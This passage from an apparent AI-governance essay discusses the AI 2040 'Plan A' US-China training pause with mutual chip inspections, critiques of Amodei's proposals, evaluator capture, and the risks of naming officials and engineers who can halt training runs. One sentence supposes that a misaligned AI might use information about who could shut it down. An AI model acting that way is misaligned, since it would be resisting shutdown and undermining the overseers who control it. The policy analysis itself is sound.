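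Until Congress acts, Amodei's plan relies on companies to restrain themselves, and not all of them are slowing down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Others think even a binding version would be too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, responded that the law should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would leave less to the agency's judgement, but somebody would still have to decide which systems it covered.

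Plan A in *AI 2040* relies on the most people and requires the most of them. In 2029, a new US president proposes a slowdown to China, and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other until each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. The two countries pause all new training for most of a year. Research then resumes in the open so that other companies and countries can catch up. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries stop making it more capable and spend several years learning how to make it trustworthy.

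Under the plan, China and the United States don't have to trust each other. Each builds its new data centres where the other's military could easily reach them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal would probably lose the chips in those data centres. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country regulates its own companies while the others check, without a global regulator. Existing companies continue to train the models.

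Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the president who proposes the deal as a hypothetical "wise statesman". This is the plan's biggest weakness as a guide to action, since nobody yet knows who that president will be. The plan needs exceptional leaders to start it, but their successors would have much less freedom, because foreign inspectors would notice a leader breaking the rules. Around 2040, governments would give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still decided everyday policy. Anyone who wanted to start a war would then need the AI's agreement, so it is crucial that the developers have got its values right.

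Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan also expects China's leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves to a deal that exposes their research and limits their military. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping a deal, but they can't make its leaders want one. China's leaders have a reason to negotiate, since they are behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but they may not have a reason to accept foreign inspectors.

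Kokotajlo himself is far from confident about Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5% to 20% that something like it happens, somewhat higher than the range in Hamamoto's account. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. That would make Plan A's first step much more like Amodei's plan, although Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

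All three proposals would let outsiders see much more of what happens inside AI companies. This access could help a cautious chief executive persuade colleagues, a president judge a company's claims, or China check an agreement. Like the rules in the invented example, it is worth having whoever makes the decisions. The value of blocking powers depends much more on who holds them, so lawmakers should take more care over who appoints and can dismiss the regulator than over the exact length of a waiting period.

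### The hazards of naming people

Naming likely decision-makers can help reformers, but it can also help anyone else who wants to influence them. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the president. It said that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Lobbyists already know to approach the president, but they might learn more from a list that identified the few officials who would set capability thresholds, or the adviser whom the president calls first.

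Companies could also try to capture those officials or the evaluators who advise them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect established companies and that the evaluators he favours are too close to Anthropic. It points out that Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Open Philanthropy, which has helped fund METR. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation work.

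These connections are a good reason for someone other than the AI company to choose and pay its evaluators. They don't show that any evaluator has been dishonest, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The claim that the rules would crush start-ups is weaker, because Amodei would apply them only to frontier companies, though the rules could still discourage a smaller company from trying to become one.

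Some people would be in more danger if their names became public. Unlike chief executives, the engineers who can stop a training run at night usually aren't famous and don't have bodyguards, and a foreign intelligence service could try to hack, bribe or threaten them. A misaligned AI system might also be able to use information about who could shut it down. Companies can publish the rules for stopping a run and the job titles of those who may do it without naming anyone. Governments need some names in an emergency, but they can exchange those privately and update them when people change jobs.

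Forecasts about who will decide can also be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the president to take over, directors may stop preparing to make hard decisions. If everyone expects the companies to decide, Congress may see no point in hiring experts, and the companies will then decide because nobody else is ready. Talk of a race with China has a similar effect when it persuades each side that the other will never slow down.

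Greenblatt's advice carries this risk too. If most people who worry about misalignment concluded that governments wouldn't act and went to work inside AI companies, fewer would be left to brief the officials who might have acted. Plans A and B would become less likely partly because people had judged them unlikely. Those who follow his advice can reduce this risk by keeping some people at work on the less likely plans, so that a president who unexpectedly wanted a deal in 2029 would have inspectors and a draft agreement ready.
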